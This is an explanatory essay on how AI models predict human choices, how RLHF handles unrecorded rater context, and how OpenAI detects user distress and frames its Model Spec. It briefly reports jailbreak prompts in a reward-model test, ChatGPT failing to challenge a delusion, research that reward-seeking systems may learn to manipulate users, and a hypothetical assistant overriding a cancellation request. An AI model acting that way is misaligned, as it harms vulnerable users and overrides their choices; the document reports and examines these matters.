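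When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take whatever is worth more on average". People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without the reasoning, its predictions followed the rule less closely (0.28) but also matched people less well (0.48). When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had done.

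Liu and colleagues also asked the models what share of people would choose each option and got similar results, with slightly lower correlations with the rule. This second question matters because predicting one person's choice can make a forecaster seem to think everyone is rational. Someone who knows that 70 percent of people take the better gamble should still name that gamble every time when asked what one person will do.

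In the second test, the models saw someone choose between sets of sweets and judged how much that person liked one of them. Taking a single sweet over two others, for instance, suggests a stronger liking than taking it over one. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, and both were close to the ranking Bayes' rule gives for a softmax chooser. This shows that the model can infer wants from choices about as people do, but not how it would interpret a tempted or misinformed diner, because nothing in the sweets task suggests that the chooser made a mistake.

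Newer models seem to predict less strategic reasoning from people, at least in one famous game. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone else guesses at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else has worked that out, the best guess is 22, and perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all guess 0. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models. For 21 of them, including GPT-5, the typical guess was 20 against people and 0 against other AI models. A guess of 20 is right if people average 30, so these models predicted that people would think only a step or two ahead. However, researchers have published results from this game for thirty years, so the models may have learned from their training data how people play it.

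*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on a wider range of games and personality surveys. In the guessing game, no model won more than 17 percent of its sessions against records of human players, though how poor that is depends on how many people were in each session. The leading general-purpose models predicted the average person fairly well, but their predictions varied only 53 to 70 percent as much as people's real answers. Part of this gap is expected, because best guesses about individuals always vary less than the individuals do. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, made predictions that varied 93 percent as much as the real answers, but it ranked 18th of the 20 at predicting individuals.

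Neither study repeats the gamble test, so it is unclear how much of the 2024 result still holds. An assistant also can't avoid the problem by working out what it would do in the user's place. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of people. Models built for reasoning chose almost rationally, and the wording of the options did not affect their choices. Conversational models were less rational but only slightly more like people.

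Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had models choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Presenting the purchase as a treat made all 12 models choose the expensive version more often, as it does with people. The researchers were testing a theory that people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. A model can therefore make the same choice as its user for different reasons, and may then choose differently from the user when prices change.

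### When nobody records the rater's mood

Developers also build assumptions about people into chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to score replies from these comparisons, and developers train the assistant to write replies that score highly. The usual scoring method assumes softmax choice, with the same utility function for all raters and no change from day to day.

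Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but does not appear in the training data. It may be who the rater was, what the instructions asked them to look for, or a hidden state such as tiredness. They prove that, with enough data, standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

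Borda count of a reply = average, over the other replies, of the chance that a rater prefers this one.

Leaving out the hidden context does no harm if it acts like the random noise in softmax choice, which is drawn afresh and independently for each option, because the replies are then ranked by their average value to raters. The ranking can be badly wrong if the context favours some replies over others. For example, raters might compare three answers to "What should I do tonight?" without anyone recording how much energy they have.

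| Rater's state | Share of ratings | Plan for going out | Plan for staying in | General tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic | 48% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tired | 48% | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Just curious | 4% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Borda count | | 49% | 49% | 52% |

Each rater prefers the answer worth more to them and picks at random if two are worth the same. Tired and curious raters both prefer the tips to the plan for going out, so the tips win that comparison 52 percent of the time. They beat the other plan just as often. Training therefore ranks the tips first, although only 4 percent of raters like them best and either plan is worth nearly five times as much on average.

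A softmax model with one utility function fits these comparisons perfectly. It scores the tips 0.08 above both plans, as if a single rater hardly cared which answer they got. More ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how answers rank by average value from comparisons alone.

Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the ratings. They can also make the assistant cautious by ranking replies by the low end of their range, which lowers the rank of any reply that some raters would score very badly.

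The researchers tested this on ratings of a chatbot's replies. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the training data did not record which standard each rater used. The researchers checked how often each scoring method preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Scoring method | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
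|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked on the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from caution, since learning a range without it made the results slightly worse. A second version of the method improved less, to 20.3 percent. These figures describe the scoring network, not a finished chatbot. Caution also suits this case because a harmful reply is disastrous by one of the two standards. In the three-answer example, a cautious method would again choose the general tips, because they are of some use to everyone. When raters simply want different things, the assistant has to find out which state its user is in.

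*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes another method, which gives each rating its own beta based on a language model's estimate of how likely it is that a bias affected the rating. This improved what the scoring network learned even when the estimates were imperfect. But the method depends on what the language model classifies as a bias, so the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for now comes from that model.

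### How OpenAI looks for signs of distress

Some deployed assistants try to recognise a user's state. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers severe symptoms such as psychosis or mania, thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

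For each kind, OpenAI wrote a guide to the signs and to good replies, had clinicians review it, and trained the model on it. ChatGPT should avoid agreeing with a delusion, mention crisis lines where appropriate and encourage contact with other people. OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common the signs are, followed by results from two tests on deliberately difficult conversations. In the first, an automated grader checked replies from GPT-5 before and after the update. In the second, clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

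| | Users showing signs in a given week | Good replies before | Good replies after | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, worked out that with 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million.

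The clinicians agreed about whether a reply was good only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A score of 92 percent therefore means the replies fit OpenAI's guide, which a fair number of clinicians might dispute in a particular case. The tests also measured the replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

Outside experts have found serious failures. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a role-play in which a character talked about "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. ChatGPT did not challenge this at first, and suggested contacting emergency services only after the character went further. This one role-play shows that the model could miss a sign most people would notice, but not how often that happens. OpenAI replied that its latest safeguards have cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent.

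False alarms are much more common than missed cases when a condition is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of users show such signs, which would be 700 people in a million. The detector would flag 630 of them along with 9,993 other people, so 94 percent of its alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but doesn't publish the rate. False alarms could also inflate its 0.07 percent estimate, since wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would account for most of it.

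As with the exhausted user, the assistant needs less certainty for a step that does little harm if it is wrong. If missing a real case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, about a 1 percent chance that the user is ill justifies asking a gentle question or giving the number of a crisis line. A step that would harm a healthy user as much as it would help an ill one needs a probability above 50 percent, and an alarm from this detector raises the probability to only 6 percent.

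### Instructions, intentions and agency

Most users are not in crisis, and for them the harder question is how far an assistant should look beyond what they ask for. OpenAI answers this in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that following specific instructions is no longer enough. It says models should also understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover, while remaining subject to human oversight.

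OpenAI's updated Model Spec has a new part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the five values. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

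A user's instructions, intent and agency can conflict. Suppose a user writes late on a bad evening, "Cancel my August holiday." The assistant has a record of the user happily planning the trip for months, so it may infer that they still want to go and will regret cancelling. If it quietly left the booking alone, it would be overruling the user based on a guess about their mood. To respect the user's agency, it could say that cancelling is free until Friday, ask whether they would like to wait, and cancel at once if they say no.

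Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The holiday is a difficult case because the same message could come from a passing mood or a change of mind. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

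### Privacy, paternalism and exploitation

An assistant has to examine what a user writes to recognise mania, and the memories it uses to interpret requests may include details of the user's worst weeks. OpenAI says it uses data from real conversations to find where risks arise. In its report on sensitive conversations, it doesn't say how long it keeps any record that a user showed signs of distress, who can see that record, or whether the user can dispute it. A wrong label could matter a lot if it affected how the assistant interpreted the user's later requests.

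Users can also lose some control when the assistant infers their state. A novelist drafting a manic character's monologue might set off the detector, and OpenAI might then move the conversation to a model the novelist didn't choose. OpenAI generally answers the charge of paternalism by pointing to the value it places on agency, including helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Agency is easier to respect when the assistant adds something, such as a question or a phone number, than when it withholds something or switches models.

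An assistant that can tell when someone is lonely could use that knowledge to keep them talking or sell them something, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that a system rewarded for satisfying its users over a long period may learn to make them easier to please.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The company describes this as a commitment about its intentions, which goes beyond what anyone can measure directly in the model's behaviour. Training ChatGPT to direct emotionally reliant users back to their friends fits this commitment, since it probably reduces the time they spend with ChatGPT.

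The promise is hard to apply because the same hour of conversation can help one person and harm another. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have turned to ChatGPT more. To keep its promise, OpenAI would have to distinguish a user who has nobody else to talk to that evening from one who stays in to talk to ChatGPT.
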